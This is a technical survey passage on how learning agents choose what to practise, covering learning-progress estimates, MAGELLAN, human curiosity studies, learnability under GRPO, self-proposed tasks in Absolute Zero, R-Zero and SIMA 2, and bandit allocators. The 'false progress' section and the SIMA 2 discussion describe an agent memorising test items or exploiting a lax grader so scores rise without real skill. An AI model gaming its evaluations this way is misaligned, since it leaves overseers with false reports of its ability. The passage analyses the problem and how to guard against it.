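At a 50% success rate, with 32 tasks in each measurement, the standard error of a gain is 12.5 percentage points. The first-day gains in the invented week would have standard errors between 10 and 12.5 points, so even the 10-point gain in mathematics would be indistinguishable from chance.

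For a 5-point gain to equal two standard errors, the agent needs 800 tasks in each of the two measurements, or 1,600 in all. Even then, chance would push the measured gain below that threshold about half the time. To detect a true 5-point gain four times out of five, the agent would need about 1,600 tasks in each measurement.

There are two ways to get by with fewer. One is to use the same tasks in both tests, so that a lucky draw of easy tasks affects both scores equally. The other is to wait. If a skill improves steadily and the agent doubles the length of both windows, the measured gain doubles and the standard error falls by 29%, so the gain is 2.8 times as large relative to the noise. But the estimate then describes an older version of the agent, and the skill may have leveled off since.

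### Counting losses as well as gains

Many allocators rank tasks by absolute learning progress, the size of the change in competence regardless of its sign, because agents can forget what they have learned. If an agent neglects mathematics and its score drops, its learning progress is negative, and an allocator that favors the largest gains will direct effort away from mathematics just when the agent needs practice. Ranking by absolute value directs effort back to mathematics when the score drops.

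In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) respond to a review of human curiosity that defined progress as a fall in prediction errors. They argue that exploration should also increase when errors rise, whether because the task has changed or because the learner is forgetting it. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell. In another study, of arithmetic problems, absolute progress explained people's behaviour better than signed progress did. They also note that there is no standard formula for learning progress, since researchers variously track prediction errors, percentages correct, competence and the precision of an internal model.

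With absolute values, noise no longer averages out to zero. Suppose a skill stuck at 50% is tested on 32 tasks each time. Its average signed change is zero, but its average absolute change is about 10 points. For a skill that really improved by 5 points, the average absolute change is 10.8, so an allocator that divides effort in proportion to these numbers would give the stuck skill almost as much effort as the improving one. Counting losses as zero separates the skills better, at 5.0 against 7.9 points, but such an allocator won't respond to forgetting. With 800 tasks in each test, the absolute changes average 2.0 and 5.0, so absolute values work well when there is enough data. The problem is also smaller for skills with a success rate near 0% or 100%, where luck has less effect.

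### Predicting progress across thousands of tasks

Data for each task becomes scarcer as the list of tasks grows. In the main *MAGELLAN* experiment, the agent had 500,000 practice attempts for 25,000 tasks. An even split would have given each task 20 attempts, far too few to measure progress on each task separately.

Gaven and colleagues used a language model as an agent in a text-based game and trained a second copy of the model to predict whether the agent would succeed. The predictor takes the instruction and a description of the scene and outputs a probability of success. It learns from the agent's 5,000 most recent attempts, with more weight on the latest. Because it represents similar tasks in similar ways, a success at growing tomatoes also raises its estimate for growing carrots.

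To turn competence into progress, the system stores the last 100 versions of the predictor's trained weights. For each task, it compares the newest version's estimate with the oldest version's:

$$\text{estimated progress} = \left| C_{\text{new}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g) \right|.$$

This requires no extra test attempts. The agent then samples tasks in proportion to its estimated progress on them, but chooses some completely at random. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

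Gaven and colleagues built the game, Little-Zoo, for this experiment. Each task combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of objects. To grow a lion, the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to the lion cub, which takes at least ten actions. In 80% of tasks the instruction is impossible, for example because there is no water or the thing to grow is a desk. Another 16% only require picking something up. The goal is to grow a plant in 3.2% of tasks, a herbivore in 0.7% and a carnivore in 0.1%, or about 25 of the 25,000 tasks.

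The experiment compared *MAGELLAN* with three other ways of choosing tasks: uniformly at random, by a two-window estimate for each task, and by a two-window estimate for each of five groups defined by experts. Each method had eight runs. *MAGELLAN* was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category of possible tasks.

The agent using expert groups still learned faster. All the impossible tasks were in one group, and the agent made its random choices by group, so only about a fifth of those choices were wasted. *MAGELLAN* made its random choices among individual tasks, four fifths of which were impossible. The grouping helped the expert version a lot, because much of Little-Zoo's difficulty is recognizing which tasks are impossible. According to Gaven and colleagues, the expert version would have failed completely if the impossible tasks had been mixed in with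 the others.

They also tested the estimates on tasks the agent had never practised. The table gives the gap between predicted and observed success rates, averaged over training, in percentage points.

| Held-out tasks | *MAGELLAN* | Estimate per task | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Grow a plant | 5 | 78 | 3 |
| Grow a herbivore | 8 | 34 | 6 |
| Grow a carnivore | 30 | 0 | 28 |
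| Average | 11 | 53 | 9 |

The per-task method has no data on new tasks, so it assigns them a success rate of zero. Its score on carnivores is perfect only because agents trained with that method never learned to grow them. The other two methods overestimated how well the agent's skill with carnivores would carry over to new cases.

Gaven and colleagues also replaced the whole list of tasks at various points in training. When the agent was learning about carnivores, *MAGELLAN* recognised similar tasks on the new list and did about as well as the expert groups. The agent found new learnable tasks sooner with the expert groups when it had been making no progress on anything, because *MAGELLAN* then had no progress to generalise from.

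The language model had 248 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to real-world settings. *HERAKLES* (2025) uses a similar predictor in another language-model agent. Pappalardo and colleagues use a more complex game and 256 goals, but their learner is not a language model. It is still unclear how well a learned predictor would guide a large model choosing between coding and web research, where tasks are more varied and success is harder to judge.

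### How people choose what to practise

People face the same problem. Ten and colleagues studied 382 people playing an online game with four families of monsters. Players guessed which of two foods a monster liked and immediately found out whether they were right. In the easiest family, the food depended on the only feature that varied. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 required rounds with each family, players could divide another 250 rounds among the families as they liked.

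Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 were told only to finish the rounds. The learning goal made players take on harder tasks, including the random family, which could not be learned. They spent 36.9% of their time on it, compared with 23.4% for the other group. They still learned more overall, and 88 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the other group.

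Ten and colleagues fitted statistical models to each player's decisions to find out what drove these choices. For most players in both groups, the best-fitting model combined the recent success rate with absolute learning progress. Among players who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those mainly drawn to low success rates, who spent more time on the random family. This does not prove that following progress caused the better results, because the researchers grouped players by how they had chosen to play. The measure of progress was also crude. It compared success rates in the first 10 and last 9 of a player's latest 15 guesses, and the absolute difference averages about 14 percentage points even for someone guessing at random.

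Other experiments suggest that progress is one influence among several. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, had 55 adults guess where cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They were more likely to switch characters when they were making less progress, and novelty also influenced their exploration. Using a similar game, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that both factors guided which character young children chose next. An earlier study, in which adults chose among 64 games, found no link between the progress they reported and what they chose next. But it relied on self-reports, and people may respond to progress they can't accurately describe.

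### Plateaus and false progress

Learning progress provides no guidance until performance changes. An agent that has failed every attempt at two tasks has the same estimate for both, zero, even if one is impossible and the other could be learned with a week of practice. Early improvement is also easy to miss. An agent whose success rate on a task has risen from zero to 1% still has a 72% chance of failing all of its next 32 attempts.

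This is why allocators make some choices at random, but doing so helps little when most tasks can't be learned. In Little-Zoo, 92% of the full set of tasks are impossible. Gaven and colleagues found that random exploration of this set took too long to find anything learnable within their computing budget, which is one reason they used a smaller set in which 80% of tasks are impossible.

When an agent stops improving at a hard task, practising easier tasks can help, if its list of tasks includes them. Oudeyer describes a humanoid robot that could move a ball only by using a joystick to control a toy crane, which could push the ball. Random movements almost never moved the ball, so practising that task directly gave the robot almost nothing to learn from. When the robot set its own goals and favoured those on which it was making progress, it first practised moving its hand, which led it to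 move the joystick, then the crane, and within a few hours the ball.

Pappalardo and colleagues tried to use prior knowledge to get past learning plateaus. Before training, they had a language model predict which tasks would help the agent learn others, and which successes would show that it was ready for a harder task. For example, an agent that can collect 32 pieces of wood is probably ready to try for 64. In the game Craftax, they compared this method with an ordinary allocator based on absolute progress, using one target task at a time. After about 1.5 billion game steps, their method had a higher mean success rate than the allocator on all three targets: 44% against 2% for reaching the dungeon, 79% against 0% for placing a furnace, and 17% against 0% for collecting 64 pieces of wood. Training only on the target task ended at 0% in all three cases.

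The ordinary allocator was at a severe disadvantage here because only progress on the target counted, so it had no reason to prefer any other task until it made some progress on the target. When all 256 goals counted equally, a standard learner got similar results with both methods. Judgements of readiness also contributed less than judgements of which tasks help with others. With readiness judgements alone, the agent never succeeded at the wood or furnace tasks.

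A second kind of failure occurs when the score rises but the skill doesn't improve. An agent may memorise the test problems, or discover that its grader accepts confident answers without checking them. The test may also have become easier. Every estimator described here would count these gains as learning progress. Allocating effort by measured progress makes the problem worse, because it favours whichever score is rising fastest, and exploiting a weak test is often quicker than learning the skill. Once the agent has fully exploited the test, its score levels off near the top. The allocator then treats the skill as mastered and directs effort elsewhere, even though the agent may have learned very little.

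The agent can guard against this by measuring progress on tasks it never trains on, with a different grader from the one that rewards its practice. It also needs to replace those tasks from time to time, because it can adapt to them through repeated testing. Replacing them means it can't reduce the number of tasks it needs by using the same ones twice. At a 50% success rate, each new measurement would need at least 800 fresh tasks to detect a 5-point gain.

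## Finding and creating practice tasks of the right difficulty

An agent that has decided to spend a day on mathematics still has to choose the problems. It may learn nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues named curriculum learning in 2009, proposing that neural networks, like school pupils, learn better when they meet easy examples before hard ones. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise circles, squares and equilateral triangles before moving on to ellipses, rectangles and other triangles. The researchers decided in advance which examples were easy. Newer methods estimate difficulty from the agent's own results and update the estimate as the agent improves.

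### Why middling difficulty teaches most

Language-model agents often practise by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

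Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its $A_i$ is 2.65 and that of each failure is −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Suppose the agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a useful group is

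$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a useful group, 8 attempts | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 83% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 34% | 0.05 |

On tasks the agent solves 5% of the time, it wastes two thirds of its groups of eight attempts. Groups of 64 are useful 96% of the time, but they take eight times as many attempts.

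The last column is a common *learnability* score. It is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, which equals half the probability that two attempts at the task give different results. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets $p$ in the formula as how often the model sees a success it can learn from, and $1-p$ as how much room it has left to improve.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that for several common algorithms, the expected improvement from one small update is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of success on the task. This bound can rule out tasks with low variance, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn from tasks with high variance. *MMR1* (2025) proves a lower bound that also grows with the variance, though one of its assumptions already ties the size of the update to the variance.

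GRPO is a partial exception. It divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes extra weight, and Foster and colleagues show that under their assumptions this cancels the dependence on $p(1-p)$. The success rate then matters only because it affects the chance of getting a useful group, meaning one with both successes and failures. With eight attempts, that chance is at least 83% for success rates between 20% and 80%, so an agent using GRPO has little reason to aim for exactly 50%.

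### Learnability and learning progress

Learnability is quicker to measure than learning progress. The agent needs only one batch of attempts instead of measurements at two different times, and it can score a single task, whereas estimating progress usually requires pooling many tasks.

But learnability measures only how mixed the results are, and results can stay mixed forever. Foster and colleagues give the example of a question about a coin flip, which keeps the maximum learnability score of 0.25 however long the model practises. Measuring progress instead avoids this problem, as it does for Schmidhuber's curious agents.

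An agent can use learning progress to choose which skill to practice and to notice when progress has stalled, and learnability to choose tasks within that skill. Neither measure helps with tasks the agent has never solved, or shows whether a task is worth learning.

Learnability also concerns only the next update. Tasks with success rates of 20% and 80% get the same score, but the agent has much more left to gain on the harder one. That may be a reason to favor hard tasks, as in the training of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 language model, where problems were sampled in proportion to their failure rate, $1-p$. *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues, however, that the latest pass rate alone measures a problem's difficulty poorly, and proposes matching difficulty to the model's current competence instead.

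### When choosing tasks beats random order

Foster and colleagues tested learnability on existing sets of mathematics questions. At each training step, their method draws at least four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest $p(1-p)$. The table compares this method with drawing questions at random for three training algorithms. The third column shows how many times fewer steps the method needed to match random drawing's best accuracy.

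| Algorithm | Training questions | Fewer steps by a factor of | Final accuracy, random → selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 2.5 | 19.1% → 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 1.9 | 51.1% → 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 | 22.8% → 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 | 53.2% → 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed problems) | 1.5 | 35.5% → 37.1% |

GRPO gained the least speed, which fits the point about its normalisation, although that run also used a different model and different questions. With PPO, the extra attempts lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps only roughly halved the training time. VinePPO already makes so many attempts per question that the selection added only 2.5%.

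Selection helped much less when the model had little left to learn from the questions. Foster and colleagues took a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning and trained it further on the same dataset. Many questions still had high learnability, but accuracy barely moved. Selection also did not narrow the gap between training and test results. On GSM8K, the model reached nearly 95% on its training questions but stayed below 60% on new ones. Earlier work is also mixed. A 2024 attempt to train language models with two curriculum methods from game-playing research did not improve on ordinary PPO.

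Selecting tasks can also help an agent that never changes its weights. *Learning What to Learn* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn by adding notes to their own context while they work with apps and code. Training on a carefully chosen subset of about 30% of the tasks matched the results of the full set, and task order measurably affected what the agents learned.

Choosing tasks is worthwhile when many tasks in the pool are currently useless to the agent. If the agent already succeeds about half the time on nearly every task, practicing them in random order wastes very little effort.

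### Agents that write their own tasks

A fixed set of questions runs out of learnable ones as the agent improves. Foster and colleagues had to double their pool of candidate questions on GSM8K to keep finding learnable ones. An agent that can write new tasks avoids this limit.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls agents *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if they set their own goals and learn to reach them. It defines a goal as a description of what to achieve and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. Language models produce descriptions easily, but the measuring function is harder to get. *Absolute Zero*, *R-Zero* and *SIMA 2* each get it in a different way.

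#### Absolute Zero: a computer runs the answer

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model as both a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

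The proposer sees some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. Python then runs the proposed program. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a package from a list of risky ones, or gives different outputs when run twice. Otherwise, the program's output becomes the answer key, so the key doesn't depend on the model's own answer.

The solver attempts the task several times. If its average success rate is $\bar r$, the proposer earns

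$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1, \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver solves only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The proposer gets no reward if the solver never succeeds, which discourages even harder tasks. If the true success rate is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$. The tasks with the highest expected reward get harder as the number of attempts increases, with a success rate of 26% for 8 attempts and 6% for 64.

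A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 without practice on any mathematics questions. The best comparison model averaged 48.6. It had trained on 57,000 curated questions but started from a different version of the base model.

In a series of tests on another 7-billion-parameter model, the variety of tasks mattered more than fine control of their difficulty, and the proposer's reward contributed surprisingly little. The full system averaged 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for tasks, the average was still 45.4. It fell to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw its earlier tasks, and to 43.3 when the system used only one of the three kinds of task.

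#### R-Zero: the model votes on the answer

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. It alternates between training two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them.

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer that the system treats as correct. The share of answers that agree with it is $\hat p$.
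2. The Challenger trains on the reward $\max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right| - \text{repetition penalty}\right)$. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do. The penalty is the share of the batch that closely resembles the question, so if a quarter of the batch are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25.
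3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and the system keeps those where between three and seven answers agree.
4. The Solver trains on the questions that remain, with a reward for matching the label. Then the next round begins.

Sorting the questions in step 3 alone takes 80,000 answers per round, a large expense for an agent on a fixed budget.

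After three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.6% to about 49% on seven sets of mathematics questions. Training the same model on human-labelled questions instead brought it to 49.0%, and doing both brought it to 51.3%. Training the Challenger made more difference here than training the proposer did in *Absolute Zero*. The 4-billion-parameter model reached only 45.0% with questions from an untrained Challenger, but for a model twice the size, training the Challenger added only 1.6 points.

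#### SIMA 2: another model judges the attempt

Many video games give an outside program no way to check whether the player has completed a task, such as walking up to a rain collector. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) uses Google's Gemini models both to set tasks and to score attempts. One model views the game and sets tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current position. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The task setter is not trained, but it receives a prompt and the agent's evaluation results, which it can use to choose tasks that practice the skills most in need of work.

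The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never played. On a fixed list of tasks, the agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average exceeded that of experienced human players. These scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that had guided the training, so they may partly show that the agent learned to do what this kind of judge scores highly.

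A second test is more convincing on that point. When the agent struggled with the game's unusual crafting menu, the task setter gave it more practice there until it could use the menu. People then told the agent to advance through the game, and it got much further than the untrained version and built a shelter within an hour. The team did not compare the task setter with random tasks, so it is unclear how much the focus on weak skills contributed.

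### When the answer key is wrong

In *R-Zero*, harder questions tend to get less reliable labels, because each label comes from a vote among ten of the Solver's answers. The vote is most trustworthy when all ten agree, but the system discards those questions as too easy. It rewards the Challenger most for questions that split the Solver's answers, which may be hard but may also be ambiguous or have no answer.

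If the Solver gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the wrong answer will win a vote over ten attempts 63% of the time and tie another 20%. Whenever the wrong answer becomes the label, training rewards the Solver for giving it.

Huang and colleagues checked the labels on 200 questions from each round against answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The labels matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Gemini found 71%, 56% and 49%, then 42% in a fourth round. The two checks differ by up to 14 points, which shows how hard it is to grade self-made questions, but accuracy falls steadily in both. Other systems show the same decline. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a fall from 72% to 61% over three rounds for VisPlay, which writes questions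 about images. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels had fallen to 35% by the fifth round.

The labels get worse mainly because the questions get harder. The first-round Solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round ones. Labels can improve when the questions stay the same. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) trained models on an existing collection of unlabelled questions, and label accuracy on that collection rose over three rounds.

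Wrong labels also do less damage than one might expect. No version of the Solver got more than 50.5% of the third-round questions right, while 63% of the voted labels were right, so the labels were still more accurate on average than the Solver's answers. *RISE* (2026) makes a similar argument about a system that practises on images. The system tolerated a moderate number of wrong labels, but became unstable in later rounds without a component that supervised question quality.

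Performance under *R-Zero* eventually declined, with the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score falling from 49.1% to 46.5% in the fourth round. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because their smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its own biases.

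Using one model to both write and solve the questions worsened the labels and the score. The labels were right only 63% of the time in the first round and 33% in the third, and the score fell from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. *Absolute Zero* also uses a single model, but Python supplies the answers, so the model's overconfidence can't affect them.

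Several systems from 2026 try to improve the labels. *AERO* replaces the vote with a correction procedure whose labels remained much more accurate than the majority's, though their accuracy also fell as the questions got harder. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the Challenger and the Solver. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the vote but also uses the ratio between the counts of the two most common answers. The leading answer is probably a better label when five answers agree and the other five are all different than when the vote splits five to four, but *R-Zero* treats the two cases alike.

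The more reliable fix is to take the answer from outside the model. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* has one model describe an image in a structured form, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions, and a checker verify each claim in the description. Programs then write questions from the description and compute the answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine as its outside source. Its proposer writes questions that take different numbers of search steps to answer, and is rewarded less for simple ones as the solver improves. Errors are still possible with an outside source, because the description of an image may be wrong, but the solver can't confirm its own mistakes by voting for them.

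### Proposers that repeat themselves

A proposer that has found one kind of high-reward question has an incentive to keep writing it. Removing the repetition penalty lowered *R-Zero*'s mathematics score from 49.1% to 45.8%, a larger drop than removing the difficulty filter, which lowered it to 47.4%.

The penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so a Challenger could avoid it by wording the same problem in many different ways or repeating questions from earlier batches. *Absolute Zero* guards against repeats by showing the proposer its earlier tasks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a successor to *R-Zero*, gives the Challenger a few human-written examples to work from and trains on mid-difficulty tasks from both the human-written and self-generated pools.

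*CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, trained a proposer to write puzzles for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A small bonus for variety was too weak to stop the proposer from settling on a single hard difficulty. The solver's accuracy fell steadily during training to 40.5%, against 59.0% for a solver trained on the ordinary fixed set of puzzles. This is only a course project, but the failure is easy to explain. The proposer's reward depended on the solver's results on the proposer's puzzles and did not measure whether the solver was getting better at the game.

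One way to avoid this kind of collapse is to keep the proposer's weights fixed. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), a fixed language model suggests revisions to existing tasks, and the current solver's results determine which revisions are kept. The curriculum still follows the solver's ability, but the proposer isn't trained on a reward it could exploit.

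## Bandit algorithms that divide training among skills

An allocator needs a rule that turns its estimates of progress into shares of the training budget, and most such rules come from the multi-armed bandit problem. Each skill is an arm, a pull is a batch of practice on that skill, and the reward is an estimate of how much the agent learned from the batch. The allocator has to favour the skill with the highest current reward while still trying the others often enough to notice when one becomes more worthwhile.

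### Payoffs that change with practice

The payoff from practising a skill is how much the agent learns, so it changes during training. It falls towards zero as the agent masters the skill, and it can rise when a skill that was slow to improve, such as web research, starts improving. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) stresses that the allocator causes much of this change by choosing what the agent practises.

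Old payoffs therefore describe an agent that no longer exists, and the allocator has to discount them. A common way is a running average $Q$ that moves part of the way towards each new payoff $r$:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}.$$

With an update rate $\alpha$ of 0.5, the last four payoffs carry 94% of the weight. The alternative is to keep only a window of recent results.

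The length of that window can determine whether the allocator does better than random choice. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, trained a language model on nine groups of puzzles and tested it on harder ones. When the training puzzles were chosen at random, the model solved 25.5% of the harder puzzles. With the allocator, it solved 30.2% using a window of 16 training steps and 29.6% using 32. It solved only 23.8% with a window of 4, where the estimates were too noisy, and 24.0% with a window of 256, where they were too old.

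### Softmax over running averages

The simplest of the three common rules keeps a running average for each skill and gives skill $i$ the share

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/\tau}}.$$

This function is the softmax, and its temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly it favours the leading skill. Suppose the temperature is 0.1, the update rate is 0.5, and the next batch of mathematics produces no learning signal.

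| | Coding | Mathematics | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of practice | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Average after a zero payoff in mathematics | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| New share | 19% | 31% | 51% |

One bad batch more than halves the share of training that goes to mathematics. At a temperature of 1, the original shares would have been 30%, 37% and 33%, and a bad batch would hardly have changed them. A low temperature therefore needs large batches or a lower update rate, or else the allocator will shift training in response to noise.

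If a skill gets no practice, its average doesn't change, even when it is out of date. This rarely matters when every batch contains hundreds of problems, since even a skill with a 9% share gets some new evidence. It matters more for an agent that spends a whole day on one skill at a time.

### Upper confidence bounds

A softmax over averages makes no distinction between an average based on five results and one based on five thousand. An upper confidence bound adds a bonus for skills with little evidence. One common version is

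$$\text{score}_i = \bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n+1)}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average payoff, $n_i$ is the number of problems practised in skill $i$, and $n$ is the total across all skills. The classic rule always picks the highest score.

Suppose the agent has practised 900 mathematics problems with an average payoff of 0.3, and 100 web-research problems with an average of 0.2. The scores are 0.42 for mathematics and 0.57 for web research, so the agent practises web research next. After 100,000 problems with the same proportions and averages, the scores are 0.32 and 0.25, so it practises mathematics next.

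The shrinking bonus makes sense when payoffs are fixed but causes problems when they drift. If the agent then ignored web research for another 100,000 problems, the bonus would rise only from 0.048 to 0.049, even though the old evidence could be worthless by then. Counting only recent practice in $n_i$ and $n$ would fix this.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which comes from a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, represents what the allocator knows about each skill's payoff as a probability distribution. For each practice problem, the allocator draws one random value from each skill's distribution and chooses the skill with the highest value.

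If the estimates are 0.3 for mathematics and 0.2 for web research, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, web research has the higher draw 24% of the time. Once more data has cut both standard deviations to 0.03, this falls to about 1%. Exploration therefore decreases as evidence accumulates, without a temperature parameter to set.

Because payoffs drift, the allocator must also keep its estimates somewhat uncertain. Yu and colleagues add 0.02 to the variance of every estimate after each update. If the agent practices every skill equally, the standard deviation under their formulas doesn't settle below about 0.39, which is large for payoffs that mostly lie between 0 and 1. McKenzie and colleagues instead raise the uncertainty about a problem the longer the agent goes without trying it.

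### Two early versions

Two research groups used bandits to choose training tasks for neural networks in 2017. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, used a softmax-based rule called Exp3.S, which gives every task at least a small share of the training. They compared several rewards and found that prediction gain, the drop in the network's error on a batch after training on that batch, was the most reliable for ordinary training. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, the network learned faster and learned more tasks with prediction gain than with training split evenly.

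Most of the other payoffs did no better than the even split on those tasks, and Graves and colleagues called uniform sampling a "surprisingly strong benchmark". They suspect that it contains a hidden curriculum, because even when tasks are sampled equally, those on which the network is improving fastest have the largest effect on its weights. Payoffs based on the size of the training update did badly in another experiment. Graves and colleagues explained this by showing that such a payoff equals true progress plus a noise term, so it favours the noisier of two tasks with equal progress. Schmidhuber's curious agents had the same problem with coin tosses.

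Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, used the absolute slope of the learning curve as the reward. One of their four selection rules, inspired by Thompson sampling, drew a recent reward at random for each task and practised the task whose draw was highest. No rule was best in both of their experiments on adding long numbers. In a Minecraft maze, training on the full maze alone achieved nothing, while the bandit did about as well as a hand-tuned curriculum. Algorithms with worst-case guarantees performed poorly in their tests because they assume nothing about rewards, whereas learning curves usually change smoothly.

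### Three systems for language models

Reinforcement learning on language models made a cheaper payoff available. The quantity $A_i$ that GRPO computes for each attempt is called the attempt's *advantage*, and its size without the sign is the absolute advantage. For a pass-or-fail task with success rate $p$, the absolute advantage averages

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.8 at 20% or 80%, and 0.2 at 1%. Training computes the advantages anyway, so the allocator needs no extra tests. Like the learnability score, though, this payoff can stay high on tasks that the agent will never learn.

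| System | Payoff | Selection rule | Number of arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Evolving Curriculum | Absolute advantage, running average | Softmax | 3 to 9 |
| DUMP | Absolute advantage, last 300 answers | Upper confidence bound, then softmax | 5 to 15 |
| PAC | Absolute advantage, adjusted for the trend in rewards | Thompson sampling | 3 or 9 |

#### Self-Evolving Curriculum

In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models practised competition mathematics and three kinds of puzzle, and each difficulty level was an arm of the bandit. The baselines were random order and a fixed progression from easy to hard.

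The smaller model improved more. On puzzles harder than any in its training, its accuracy was 54.2% with the bandit and 47.9% with random order for Countdown, 34.5% and 28.5% for logic grids, and 38.1% and 31.3% for number patterns. The larger model gained 3.4 points over random order on logic grids but lost 1.1 on Countdown and 1.8 on number patterns. Chen and colleagues also highlight a 33% relative gain for the smaller model on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but this was a rise from 7.5% to 10%, or less than one extra problem.

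The bandit changed the smaller model's practice only mildly. Those runs used a temperature of 1, and the absolute advantage cannot average more than 1, so the level with the highest average could never get more than about 2.7 times as much practice as the level with the lowest. It is encouraging that such a mild change could add six points or more, but the size of the gain is also a reason to repeat the runs.

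When Chen and colleagues mixed all three kinds of puzzle, using nine arms, the bandit again beat random order on the harder versions of each, by 1.0 points on Countdown, 5.8 on logic grids and 7.6 on patterns. It also beat random order on Countdown with two other training algorithms in place of GRPO. The researchers left comparisons with other payoffs and selection rules to future work, so their experiments do not show which part of the design produced the gains.

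#### DUMP

In *DUMP*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of the same two sizes and compared their bandit only with uniform sampling. They gave 2 points for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. On five groups of mathematics problems, the average score rose from −0.59 to −0.43. All of the gain came from two groups of older competition problems. Scores on two groups of newer competition problems did not change, and scores on grade-school problems fell slightly.

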